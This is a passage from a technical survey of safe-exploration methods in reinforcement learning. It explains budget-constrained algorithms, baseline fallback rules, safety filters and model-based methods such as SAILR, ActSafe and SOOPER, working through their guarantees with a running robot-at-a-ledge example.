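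SWEET also takes some actions at random. Huang and colleagues scale the total cost of an episode to at most 1. Under this scaling, taking a random action with probability $\epsilon_0$ at each of $t$ steps raises the expected cost by at most $\epsilon_0 t$. They subtract this amount from the budget in advance. For example, two steps that each have a 1 per cent chance of a random action use 0.02 of the slack.

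The new task may need a policy that would have been too dangerous to run in every episode during exploration. The agent may still have learned about it, because it could run the policy occasionally and the baseline the rest of the time. Huang and colleagues require $U$ to be concave, so the uncertainty of such a mixture is at least the weighted average of the two policies' uncertainties. If the agent could run a policy in one episode out of ten, and every permitted mixture has an uncertainty below the threshold, the policy's own uncertainty is at most ten times the threshold.

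SWEET stays within the budget throughout exploration with high probability, and the number of episodes it needs matches the best results for exploration without constraints up to constant factors. This is consistent with the regret bounds above because a reward-free agent has no reward to lose while it explores, so the only drawback of using the baseline is the extra episodes.

### When no safe policy is known

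If the agent knows only that a safe policy exists, it cannot promise to stay within the budget from the first episode. Liu and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for this case. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, keeps the quantity

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big)$$

below a limit that does not depend on the number of episodes. An episode below the budget has a negative term in the sum, so it can offset an earlier or later episode that goes over.

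The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward minus a multiple of its estimated cost. Both estimates are optimistic, so at first the agent explores freely and may go far over the budget $d$. After episode $k$, the multiplier rises if the estimated cost was above $d - \epsilon_k$ and falls if it was below. The margin $\epsilon_k$, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$, makes the agent aim below the budget for long enough to offset the earlier violations.

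The limit on the net violation is constant but can be very large. It is at least proportional to the number of episodes before $\epsilon_k$ falls to half the slack, which is about 1.1 billion in the four-state example. In a run of ten million episodes, the theorem would not rule out the agent using the most dangerous policy in every episode.

Offsetting also lets a robot satisfy the guarantee while often exceeding the budget. If it alternates between the detour and the fast crossing, its expected costs are 0 and 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, its net violation is zero, although it exceeds the budget in every second episode. Yu and colleagues note that learning algorithms do oscillate like this in practice. They prefer to count only the excesses, which would add up to 50 over 1,000 episodes.

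The difference may matter little to the robot's owner, because over 1,000 episodes the alternating robot should fall about 100 times, as should one that uses its full budget of 0.1 in every episode. It matters more if each episode exposes a different person to the danger. Being more cautious with the next patient does not help a patient whose treatment carried twice the permitted risk.

Zuo and Stradi describe a stricter alternative, CV-OPS, which also starts without a safe policy. It first searches for a policy with a slack of at least $\rho/2$, where $\rho$ is the largest available slack, and violates the budget only during that search. Its total violation, counting only the amounts over budget, is at most of order $1/\rho^4$, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the environment. The $1/\rho^4$ factor is 16 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 10,000 when it is 0.1.

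## Handing control back to the baseline during an episode

The algorithms in the previous section choose a policy before each episode and follow it to the end. If that policy is dangerous at a single point, they have to give up all of it, at least in some episodes. A fallback rule decides again at every step:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The cost critic estimates how much harm would follow if the robot took that action and the baseline acted from then on.
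3. If the estimate passes a test, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the baseline chooses the action.
4. The robot arrives in a new state, and the loop starts again.

If the learner turns onto the shortcut and then chooses a fast step at the ledge, a fallback rule can allow the turn and replace only the fast step with the baseline's careful one. This lowers the risk of a fall from 0.2 to 0.05, within the budget of 0.1. The robot also gains experience of the ledge, which it would never get by following the baseline alone.

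### Falling back in unfamiliar states

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues described an early version in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They paired a safety function, which judges whether an action is safe, with a backup policy that takes over when it isn't.

Learning a safety function from failures requires examples of failure. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) avoids this requirement by treating unfamiliar states as dangerous. Its algorithm, PI-SRL, has two stages. In the first, the agent imitates the baseline by storing cases, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and an estimate of the state's value. When it reaches a new state, it repeats the action stored with the nearest state.

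In the second stage, the agent adds small random changes to these actions to look for improvements. It measures the risk of a state $s$ by its distance from the stored states $s_i$:

$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_i \lVert s - s_i\rVert < \theta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the risk is 1, the baseline takes over until the agent is back in a familiar state. As the agent finds better behaviour, it adjusts the set of cases and can drop those it no longer needs.

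The designer controls the danger by setting the size of the random changes, which are Gaussian noise. With no noise, the agent repeats what the baseline did and discovers nothing. With a little noise, it finds new routes near the old ones and sometimes enters unknown states, where the baseline takes over. A lot of noise leads to more discoveries but also more damage.

García and Fernández applied PI-SRL to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a simulated business. The failures to avoid were car crashes, a fallen pole, helicopter crashes and bankruptcy. They could not compare PI-SRL with the best possible way of exploring, because nobody knows what that is for tasks this complex.

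The distance test needs no recorded failures, but it measures how familiar a state is rather than how safe it is. If the baseline walks 0.3 metres from a cliff edge and $\theta$ is 0.5 metres, the edge counts as familiar, and the robot can fall without triggering the rule. García and Fernández exclude this case by assuming that no error state lies within the known region. The rule also interrupts the agent in unfamiliar states that are harmless.

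The test also applies to states, so the agent learns that it has gone too far only after it has acted. One large random change could take it from a familiar state straight into a failure. Normally distributed noise falls more than three standard deviations from its mean about 0.27 per cent of the time, so an agent that adds such noise to one action component for 10,000 steps should expect about 27 changes that large. Even when the rule works, it hands control to the baseline in states that the stored demonstrations do not cover, and the method assumes that the baseline can recover from those states.

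In *Recovery RL* (2021), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues used a learned cost critic to decide when to hand over control. They trained the critic and a recovery policy on data collected before the task began, and the recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. The operator therefore doesn't need a finished baseline, but the earlier data must contain enough examples of danger for the critic to learn what to avoid.

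### Comparing a proposal with the baseline's own action

Like SQRL, Recovery RL rejects an action when its predicted risk exceeds a fixed limit. This can increase the risk when every action is dangerous. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the robot onto loose stones. The baseline's next step would end in a fall with probability 0.5, and the learner's with probability 0.4. With a limit of 0.1, Recovery RL rejects the learner's step and gives control to the baseline, which is more likely to fall.

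Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the proposal with what the baseline would do in the same state. Their algorithm, SAILR, intervenes when

$$\hat Q_c(s,a) - \hat Q_c(s,\pi_0) > \eta,$$

where $\hat Q_c(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for the proposed action, $\hat Q_c(s,\pi_0)$ is its average over the baseline's own actions, and $\eta$ is a threshold. The left side is the estimated cost advantage of the proposal. On the loose stones it is $-0.1$, so the learner may act.

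On the robot's usual route, the turn onto the shortcut has an advantage of 0.05, and the fast step at the ledge has an advantage of 0.15. A threshold of 0 keeps the robot on the detour. With a threshold of 0.05, it may take the shortcut but must step carefully, so its risk is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.15, it may turn and then step fast, and its risk is 0.2 because each action passes the test separately but the added risks accumulate.

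### Why the baseline need only be safe from the start

SAILR requires the baseline to be safe only from the states where episodes begin, even though it can take over at any moment.

By the performance difference lemma, an episode's expected cost is the baseline's expected cost from the start plus the expected sum of the advantages of the actions the agent takes. The baseline's own actions have an average advantage of zero. If the critic is exact and the threshold is zero, the learner can never take an action with a positive advantage, so the episode's expected cost cannot exceed the baseline's, whatever the learner proposes.

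Suppose the baseline always falls on a certain icy slope. A proposed action that leads to the slope with probability 0.3 has an expected future cost of at least 0.3. The rule blocks the proposed action if the baseline's action in the same state is harmless. The agent stays safe because it is unlikely to reach the slope, so the baseline's behaviour there doesn't matter.

However, the critic must predict that the baseline would fall on the slope, so the coverage problem remains. SAILR requires less of the baseline, but its critic must still be accurate in every state the learner might reach.

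### What a small critic error does to the bound

Wagener and colleagues prove how safe the agent is when the critic is imperfect. Let $\sigma$ be the most by which the critic's estimates violate the Bellman relation in the unsafe direction, so that for every safe state and every action

$$\hat Q_c(s,a) + \sigma \;\ge\; c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_c(s',\pi_0)\big].$$

The learner with the fallback rule, written $\pi'$, then satisfies

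$$J_c(\pi') \;\le\; \hat Q_c(s_0,\pi_0) + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The cost is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Because of the discount factor, $J_c$ is the chance of failing in an episode that ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average.

Suppose the baseline fails with probability 0.01, the threshold is zero, and every estimate is within 0.0005 of the truth. An action's estimate may be too low by 0.0005, while the estimate for the next state is too high by the same amount. Together they give $\sigma = (1+0.99)\times 0.0005 \approx 0.001$. The bound divides this by 0.01, which adds about 0.10. The estimate at the start may also be 0.0005 too high, so the guarantee is

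$$0.0105 + 0.0995 = 0.11,$$

eleven times the baseline's own failure rate. A sharper inequality in the proof lowers this only to 0.10. An accuracy of 0.0005 is already very demanding: estimating a failure rate of 0.01 that closely by direct trials, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 150,000 episodes from a single state and action.

The direction of the critic's error matters. If the critic overestimates every value by exactly 0.0005, the Bellman condition holds with $\sigma = 0$, and the guarantee is 0.0105. But overestimating danger in only some places can make the agent less safe. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the critic wrongly rates the careful step at the ledge at 0.2, the same as the fast step. The fast step now appears no worse than the baseline's action, so the rule allows it. If the critic still rates the turn onto the shortcut at 0.05, the robot can take the shortcut and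 cross fast, with a risk of 0.2. The fallback rule therefore needs estimates that err high for the proposed action and low for the baseline's. When Wagener and colleagues used neural networks, they followed this principle by training two critics of each kind, taking the larger estimate for the proposal and subtracting the smaller estimate for the baseline.

The threshold has the same effect on the bound as a critic error. With a perfect critic, a baseline failure rate of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1, the threshold can be at most $0.09 \times 0.01 = 0.0009$, because the guarantee must hold even if the learner uses the full threshold at every step. A threshold this small rules out the shortcut, even though the shortcut's extra risk of 0.05 comes in a single step and would fit within the budget. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, avoids this problem by testing against a budget for the whole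 episode.

### Learning from interrupted episodes

After an intervention, the baseline steers the robot to safety. If the data show only that the episode went well, the learner may come to favor the dangerous action it proposed. SAILR trains the learner on an altered record that ends at the intervention. The last entry contains the action the learner proposed, with a penalty of $-1$ in place of the reward.

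Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these records, since they contain no separate cost constraint. The best policy for the altered problem never triggers the fallback rule, as long as every state with a forbidden action also has a permitted one. A threshold of zero or more guarantees a permitted action, because the action with the lowest estimated danger can't be worse than the baseline's average.

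Wagener and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without this property. Suppose a step earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the rule forbids every action. The learner then receives a discounted penalty of 0.99, which leaves a net gain of 0.01. If every alternative earns nothing, the best policy takes that step. When the same policy runs without the fallback rule after training, it enters the unsafe state.

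SAILR also has a guarantee for the learner acting without the fallback rule after training. Let $\varepsilon$ be the expected reward by which the learner falls short of the best policy in the altered problem. Its failure rate is then at most the bound for training plus $\varepsilon$. How strict this condition is depends on the scale of the rewards. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an episode can earn up to 100. A learner that falls short by 0.1, one thousandth of that maximum, may fail 10 percentage points more often than the bound for training allows. A larger penalty reduces this added term in proportion, but very large penalties make the learner's updates noisy.

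The loss in reward depends on how often the rule would interrupt a good policy. If $P$ is the discounted probability that it would interrupt the comparison policy, the learner's expected reward is at most $2P/(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon$ below that policy's. With $P = 0.01$, the first term is 2 out of a possible 100. For the robot with a threshold of zero, the rule always blocks the turn onto the shortcut, so the robot learns to take the detour. In this case $P$ is 1, and the bound is too loose to be informative.

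### How SAILR performed

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle with a radius of 5, but had to stay within 2.5 of the centre line. The baseline policy braked to a stop. In the second, a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah earned reward for speed while keeping one part of its body between two heights. They compared SAILR with constrained policy optimization, with a method that learns a multiplier on cost, and with a version of that method that uses a conservative critic to screen actions. They ran the first task ten times and the second eight times.

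On the circle task, all three versions of SAILR had fewer violations in training than the other methods, and their final policies, run without the fallback rule, were safer and earned more reward. On the running task, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training, and its final reward was similar to that of constrained policy optimization.

The learner must always have a permitted action, as one version on the running task shows. That version predicted only the next step and ended the episode if the robot's height was about to leave the permitted range. It had no violations in training, but its final policy was consistently unsafe on its own. A robot that is already tipping over may have no action left that keeps its height in range. Ending the episode also can't protect a real robot in mid-stride, as it does a simulated one. A version that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies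 that were consistently safe on their own.

The comparison favours SAILR because its versions had information that the other methods lacked. Some used a model of the robot's motion, in some cases with the wrong mass. Another trained its critic beforehand on ten million points spread evenly over all states and actions. The point robot needs a distance of 2 to stop from its top speed of 2, so many of those points led to violations even with the baseline braking. A simulator can supply such data at no risk, but a real robot would have to commit many violations to collect them.

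The critics also used a cost that rose gradually as the robot approached the boundary. When the cost applied only to crossing the boundary, only the version with a correct model of the robot was both safe in training and successful afterwards. With this cost and the wrong mass in the model, violations kept accumulating, and the learned policy's reward and safety deteriorated. This agrees with the theory, which predicts that small critic errors can do a lot of damage.

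For two of the versions, the evidence of safety comes from the simulations, because the bound is too loose to explain their good results. They used thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2 with a discount factor of 0.99. Even with a perfect critic, these settings add 8 and 20 to the upper bound on the failure probability, which can't exceed 1. The sharper inequality still gives upper bounds of at least 0.89 and 0.95.

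### Keeping the filter after training

Another way to handle a learner that may be unsafe on its own is to always run it with the fallback mechanism. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) treats this mechanism, which it calls a safety filter, as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action, the filter replaces it if necessary, and the learner receives the resulting reward. The learner gets no penalty and needs no information about the filter. After training, the operator runs the learner with the same filter.

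They prove that filtering actions does not reduce reward in the long run if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter keeps the agent inside the largest region in which it can remain safe forever, and it changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of this region. If an algorithm finds the best policy for the filtered environment, that policy and the filter together get as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The agent also never fails during training, because the filter checks every action.

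This theorem answers the objection that interventions inevitably hold back learning, but its assumptions are strong. The designer must know which actions are safe before the learner starts, which is what agents in this field are trying to learn. The theorem also assumes a fixed filter. When the filter is a critic that is still learning, each update changes which actions it rejects, so the learner's environment keeps changing.

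"No cost in reward" also assumes the strict standard, which requires a zero probability of failure and so rules out the shortcut. The filter loses no reward by that standard when it keeps the robot on the detour, but compared with a budget of 0.1, it gives up all the reward that the shortcut would have earned.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it followed a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used a fallback policy trained in the simulator. One filter relied on a learned estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could still stop without hitting anything.

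In five runs of each task, the filter that simulated the outcome prevented every violation. The filter that used the learned estimate allowed some, though fewer than constrained policy optimization or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended on a violation. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the other methods. On the circle task, the learner with the simulating filter also learned faster and earned the highest reward, probably because it spent less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

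The zero count depends on an accurate simulator at every step and a known safe state, in this case a stationary car. The counts also cover only the driving policy's training, not the practice in which the fallback policy learned to avoid collisions. The results support the claim that a good filter doesn't have to harm learning, but they don't show how to obtain one without a simulator.

A learner trained this way may keep proposing dangerous actions, since the filter hides their consequences. Oh and colleagues mention earlier reports of agents that repeatedly triggered their filters and wavered between the learner's action and the correction. If the filter breaks or someone removes it, the learner's training will not have taught it to be safe. SAILR addresses this risk with its penalties, which Wagener and colleagues note are useful when the filter needs resources that are available only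 in training, such as a slow planner.

### When different proposals have the same result

A filter can also replace a learner's dangerous action with the nearest safe one, a method engineers call action projection. If the fastest safe speed at some point is 1 metre per second, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 2 or 5 metres per second to 1.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect action aliasing. Both proposals produce the same motion, so they earn the same reward and lead to the same next state. An accurate reward critic therefore gives them the same value. Its output is flat between 2 and 5, so a learner that follows the slope isn't pushed to slow down. Handing control to the baseline has a similar effect, since every rejected proposal in a state has the same consequences.

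A designer can train through such a filter in two ways. The first is to treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, and have the critic rate the original proposals. The second is to treat it as the last layer of the policy, so that the critic rates only safe actions and the learner calculates how a change in its proposal would change the projected action. The result is zero in the direction the filter corrects, because a filter that reduces 5 to 1 also reduces 4.9 to 1. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same best achievable reward, and that they produce identical updates for a class of algorithms with randomised policies whose critics rate only states. For policies that choose a single action in each state, the two approaches can learn differently.

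The usual remedy when the filter is part of the environment is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$h = w\,\lVert a - a_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the proposal, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the action after projection and $w$ is a weight. With $w = 1$, the proposal of 2 has a penalty of 1 and the proposal of 5 has a penalty of 16. The learner can now tell which way to move. According to earlier experiments that Markgraf and colleagues cite, proportional penalties often work better than constant ones.

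If the filter is part of the policy, a similar term in the training objective moves proposed actions towards the boundary of the safe set. The term has no effect once a proposed action reaches the boundary, even if the best action lies further inside, and it doesn't account for corrections later in the episode. Markgraf and colleagues therefore added a second critic that predicts the total future penalties.

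They tested these options with seven training runs each on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering past obstacles and managing a building's energy use. Without penalties, and with a policy that chose a single action in each state, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better than putting it inside the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged. With the added terms, the best version with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the penalised environment approach on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

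An inaccurate critic can help here, because the slope vanishes completely only if the critic learns that all the rejected proposals have equal value. In practice, the critic's errors leave some slope, which may explain why learning with the filter in the environment never broke down. With randomised policies, penalties considerably improved the pendulum and quadrotor results but slightly reduced reward on the obstacle task, where the best path runs close to the danger. A large penalty weight could also hurt performance on the pendulum.

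Interventions can therefore distort learning, but how much depends on what the designer does with the rejected actions. These experiments used safe sets that the researchers could specify or compute in advance, so they provide little evidence about a filter whose critic is inaccurate.

### Scaling actions down

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, do without a baseline. A second network, the regulator, multiplies each component of the learner's action by a factor between 0 and 1, so the learner's action always has some influence on what the robot does. For an action with one component, the regulator chooses the factor $\rho$ to minimise

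$$\beta\,Q_c(s,\rho a) - \lambda\ln\rho,$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The first term favours smaller actions if they are safer. The second grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero, which stops the regulator from freezing the robot.

Suppose an action has a predicted cost of 0.2 at full strength, and the cost falls in proportion to $\rho$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the best factor is 0.25, which lowers the predicted cost to 0.05. An action with a predicted cost of 0.4 gets a factor of 0.125 and also ends up at 0.05. In this simple case, the regulator holds the predicted cost at $\lambda/\beta$ at every step. Dawood and colleagues state a goal of zero expected cost, but the term that keeps the robot moving prevents the regulator from reaching it here.

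Scaling preserves differences between proposed actions that projection removes. If the regulator halves two proposals of 2 and 5, they become 1 and 2.5, so the learner can still learn that their results differ. But scaling works only if a weaker action is safer, as it is for a fast step at the ledge or a robot arm that pushes too hard. A car approaching a wall needs full braking, and a falling helicopter needs full thrust. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken an action but can't turn acceleration into braking, whereas a baseline can take a completely different action. Dawood and colleagues argue that cost increases with the size of the action in many robotic tasks, and suggest designing the cost signal to reflect this.

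In reported tests on simulated movement tasks, the regulator led to up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods and, in some comparisons, more than ten times the reward. These are the most favourable comparisons, and each method had three runs. The regulator needs no model of the robot and no data collected in advance, so its critics learn about danger from violations during training. The critics train on the scaled actions, but the regulator also uses them to estimate the danger of the original proposed actions, which the robot may never have carried out at full strength. Early in training, those estimates rest on little data, and there is no baseline policy to take over if they are wrong.

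## Exploring beyond the baseline with a learned model

A fallback rule with pessimistic estimates can keep an agent near its baseline, because the rule blocks untried actions and the agent never learns that some of them are safe. The algorithms that count visits avoid this problem by using slack in the safety constraint to try unknown routes. But a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many untried actions and can't test each one, so it needs to use data about one action to estimate the safety of similar actions.

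### Certifying what lies next to the known

Suppose the danger of the ledge depends on the robot's speed, rising in a straight line from 0.05 at 0.5 metres per second to 0.2 at 1 metre per second. The designer doesn't know these figures, but does know that an extra metre per second can add at most 0.4 to the risk. If $u(v)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the risk at speed $v$, the risk at another speed $v'$ is at most

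$$u(v) + 0.4\,|v'-v|.$$

With a budget of 0.1 and a pessimistic estimate of 0.08 at 0.5 metres per second, the robot may also cross at up to 0.55, although it has never crossed that fast. More crossings at 0.5 lower the estimate to 0.06 and extend the range to 0.6. But a valid estimate can't fall below the true risk of 0.05, so no amount of data at 0.5 will certify a speed above 0.625. To certify higher speeds, the robot has to collect data near the edge of the safe range. At 0.6 the true risk is 0.08, and enough crossings there certify speeds up to almost 0.65.

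*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) applies this reasoning in an algorithm called SafeOpt. SafeOpt looks for the best setting of a system, such as the gain of a controller, while testing only settings that it has certified as safe. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every setting. The standard deviation is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt tests the most uncertain of the certified settings that might be the best or might enlarge the certified set. An algorithm that only looked for high reward could skip a mediocre setting at the edge of the certified set and miss a much better one just beyond it.

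*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, the 2016 work with the simulated rover, extended the idea to an agent that has to travel. Before sending the rover to test a distant patch of ground, the algorithm checks that the patch is safe and that the rover has a safe path there and a safe way out.

These methods work best when the agent can measure safety on a graded scale, such as the steepness of a slope. If the robot at the ledge can observe only falls, it needs roughly 1,300 crossings at 0.5 metres per second to bring the pessimistic estimate down to 0.06, and about 65 of them will end in a fall. SafeOpt and its successors must also track the safe set explicitly. They have safely tuned real machines with little data, but only machines whose controllers have a few adjustable parameters.

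### Expanding first and earning later

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, apply the same principle to whole policies. Their agent knows the reward and cost of every state and action but not where its actions lead. The next state is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t) + \text{noise},$$

where $f$ is unknown but smooth. From its data, the agent fits a model with a mean prediction $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ for every state and action. All functions within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the mean count as plausible, with $\beta_n$ chosen so that the true $f$ is among them with high probability in every episode. The pessimistic cost $P_n(\pi)$ of a policy is the highest expected cost it would have under any plausible function.

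The agent starts with at least one policy known to be safe. A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in it satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d.$$

$D$ bounds how much the costs of the two policies can differ, given how differently they act. It corresponds to $0.4\,|v'-v|$ in the example, but is much looser. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the smoothness constants are 1. If two policies differ by 0.001 in every action, $D$ is about 100, the most an episode can cost. With a slack of 0.1, one expansion could change each action by about a millionth.

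As and colleagues acknowledge that this algorithm is hard to run in continuous problems, and their practical version leaves out $D$. The practical version accepts any policy whose own pessimistic cost is within the budget. Such a policy is safe if the true $f$ is plausible, and it can be very different from the starting policy as long as the model's predictions of where it leads have low uncertainty.

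ActSafe has two stages. In the first, which lasts a fixed number of episodes $n^*$, the agent ignores reward and chooses the safe policy whose path the model is most uncertain about. The new data shrink the set of plausible functions, which lowers the pessimistic costs and lets more policies qualify as safe. In the second stage, the agent maximises reward within this enlarged set of policies. With high probability, every policy it runs is within the budget, and after $n^*$ episodes it can find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one that a given number of expansions could reach. The required $n^*$ grows at least as fast as $T^6/\epsilon^2$, where $T$ is the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

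The theorem gives no lower bound on the reward the agent earns during those $n^*$ episodes. A delivery robot could spend all of them mapping unfamiliar corridors, even ones irrelevant to its deliveries, and deliver nothing.

In the first experiments, ActSafe explored for ten episodes on each of two standard problems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, and incurred no safety cost. A version that relied on the mean prediction and an explorer with no safety constraint both incurred costs, but ended with higher rewards. The researchers then replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and trained a simulated robot to navigate from camera images, with ten runs per task. ActSafe exceeded the cost limit much less than three earlier methods and earned slightly less reward than one of them. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, ActSafe did far better than a version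 that pursued reward from the beginning.

Before each image-based run, the agent collected 200,000 steps of data, under 5 per cent of the total, in a warm-up where violations carried no penalty. This warm-up took the place of a safe starting policy. The results therefore support the claim that uncertainty estimates reduce violations once the agent has a reasonable model, but they don't test safety from the first episode.

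### A running total checked against the budget

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, improves reward and enlarges the safe region at the same time. Like DOPE, it uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, but it bases them on a learned model instead of visit counts. Its baseline policy may come from a simulator or from old data.

During an episode, the agent needs a pessimistic estimate of what would happen if it took an action and then handed over to the baseline. Finding the worst plausible function for this is too hard to compute. SOOPER instead follows the model's mean prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty to the cost of each step:

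$$\tilde Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big],$$

where the first action is $a$ and the baseline chooses all the later ones. An ordinary cost critic can learn this sum, because the charge is just another cost. If $\lambda$ is large enough, $\tilde Q_c$ is at least as high as the expected cost under the worst plausible function. A wrong prediction can put the agent in the wrong state, and the future cost from there can be off by up to $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, with $C_{\max}$ the largest cost of a step. The required $\lambda$ is therefore proportional to this quantity.

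The agent also keeps a running total $C_t$ of the discounted costs it has actually incurred since the episode began. At step $t$ the learner's action goes ahead only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t\,\tilde Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Otherwise the baseline acts. Suppose the budget is 1, the costs so far add up to 0.5, and the discount weight $\gamma^t$ is 0.8. The model predicts a future cost of 0.45 and adds 0.25 for uncertainty, so $\tilde Q_c$ is 0.7. The test gives $0.5 + 0.8\times 0.7 = 1.06$, and the baseline takes over. In a later episode the agent reaches the same state with the same total cost so far, but more data have reduced the amount added for uncertainty to 0.1. Now $\tilde Q_c$ is 0.55 and the test gives 0.94, so the learner may act, even though the action is as dangerous as before.

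With a threshold of zero, SAILR forbids anything riskier than the baseline and keeps the robot on the detour. SOOPER compares the shortcut's risk of 0.05 with the budget of 0.1 and allows the turn if the penalty for uncertainty is below 0.05. At the ledge it rejects the fast step, whose risk is 0.2, and the baseline steps carefully instead, so the robot gets the shortcut's reward at half the permitted risk.

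### Practising inside the model

SOOPER trains the learner on simulated episodes generated by the model, where dangerous actions cause no real harm. It applies the same test to simulated actions as to real ones. If an action would trigger the baseline, the episode ends and the learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would have earned from that state.

This final reward estimates what the baseline would earn after a handover. If the baseline would earn 4 from some state, the learner gains by finding a safe route that earns 7, and it loses nothing by handing over when no safe route earns more than 4. Because SOOPER's estimate is pessimistic, a policy with the fallback rule earns at least as much under the true dynamics as this scoring predicts. SAILR also ends its training records at a handover, but with a fixed penalty that the designer has to choose.

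The learner also gets a bonus in proportion to the model's uncertainty, so it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward with the final payment included. The first part of the bonus encourages the learner to look for better rewards. The second encourages it to collect data that will lower the pessimistic costs and so allow more actions later. The same uncertainty thus attracts the learner and makes the fallback rule stricter. Together they send the agent to places that are unfamiliar but not so unfamiliar that the test fails, much as SafeOpt tests settings near the edge of its safe set.

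Wendl and colleagues tested these parts separately. Without the early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs on two tasks, since it never learned that its actions were triggering the baseline. With them, the baseline took over less and less often. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, average regret was lowest with a medium-sized bonus. A small bonus left the safe region too narrow, and a large one made the agent explore at the expense of reward.

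### The two theorems

The first theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes that the baseline meets the budget under every initially plausible function, that the noise is Gaussian, and that $f$ has a known degree of smoothness.

The second theorem bounds the regret over $N$ episodes by a constant times

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N,$$

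where $\Gamma$ measures the most that the data could reveal about $f$. The proof shows that the reward lost in an episode is at most a constant times the model's uncertainty along the path the agent took. Each visit reduces the uncertainty there, so the total grows slowly. This covers the whole learning period, which is the advantage over ActSafe's guarantee. However, $\Gamma$ itself grows with $N$. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which holds for very smooth functions but not for rougher ones.

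The constants are large, as they are for the counting algorithms. For a system with four state variables, noise of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 and $\beta_n = 2$, the theorem requires $\lambda$ to be about 5,900. The total penalty for uncertainty would then stay below 0.1 only if the model were certain of the next state to within about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ at every step. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was a tunable setting. Larger values made the agent satisfy the limit more reliably but earn somewhat less reward.

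The proof that the agent escapes the deadlock also depends on the baseline behaving randomly. When the test blocks an action of the best policy, the baseline acts instead, and the agent must still learn something about the blocked action. The proof guarantees this by assuming that the baseline adds Gaussian noise to its actions, so that it occasionally takes something close to any possible action. The regret bound includes the factor

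$$e^{D_A^2/(2\sigma_a^2)},$$

where $D_A$ is the greatest distance between two actions and $\sigma_a$ is the size of the noise. With two controls that each range from $-1$ to 1, $D_A^2$ is 8. A baseline with noise of 0.2 then makes this factor about $10^{43}$. In practice an agent can learn about a blocked action from similar actions that it was allowed to take, and the experiments suggest that it does. But the theorem doesn't show that this will happen in a reasonable time.

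### A budget that refills after good luck

A longer version of the ledge example shows a more serious problem with the safety theorem. Suppose the robot's route has ten ledges in a row. Before each ledge, the robot can leave the route by a safe path, and the baseline would do so. If the robot has already turned onto a ledge, the baseline crosses it carefully, with a risk of 0.05, and then leaves the route.

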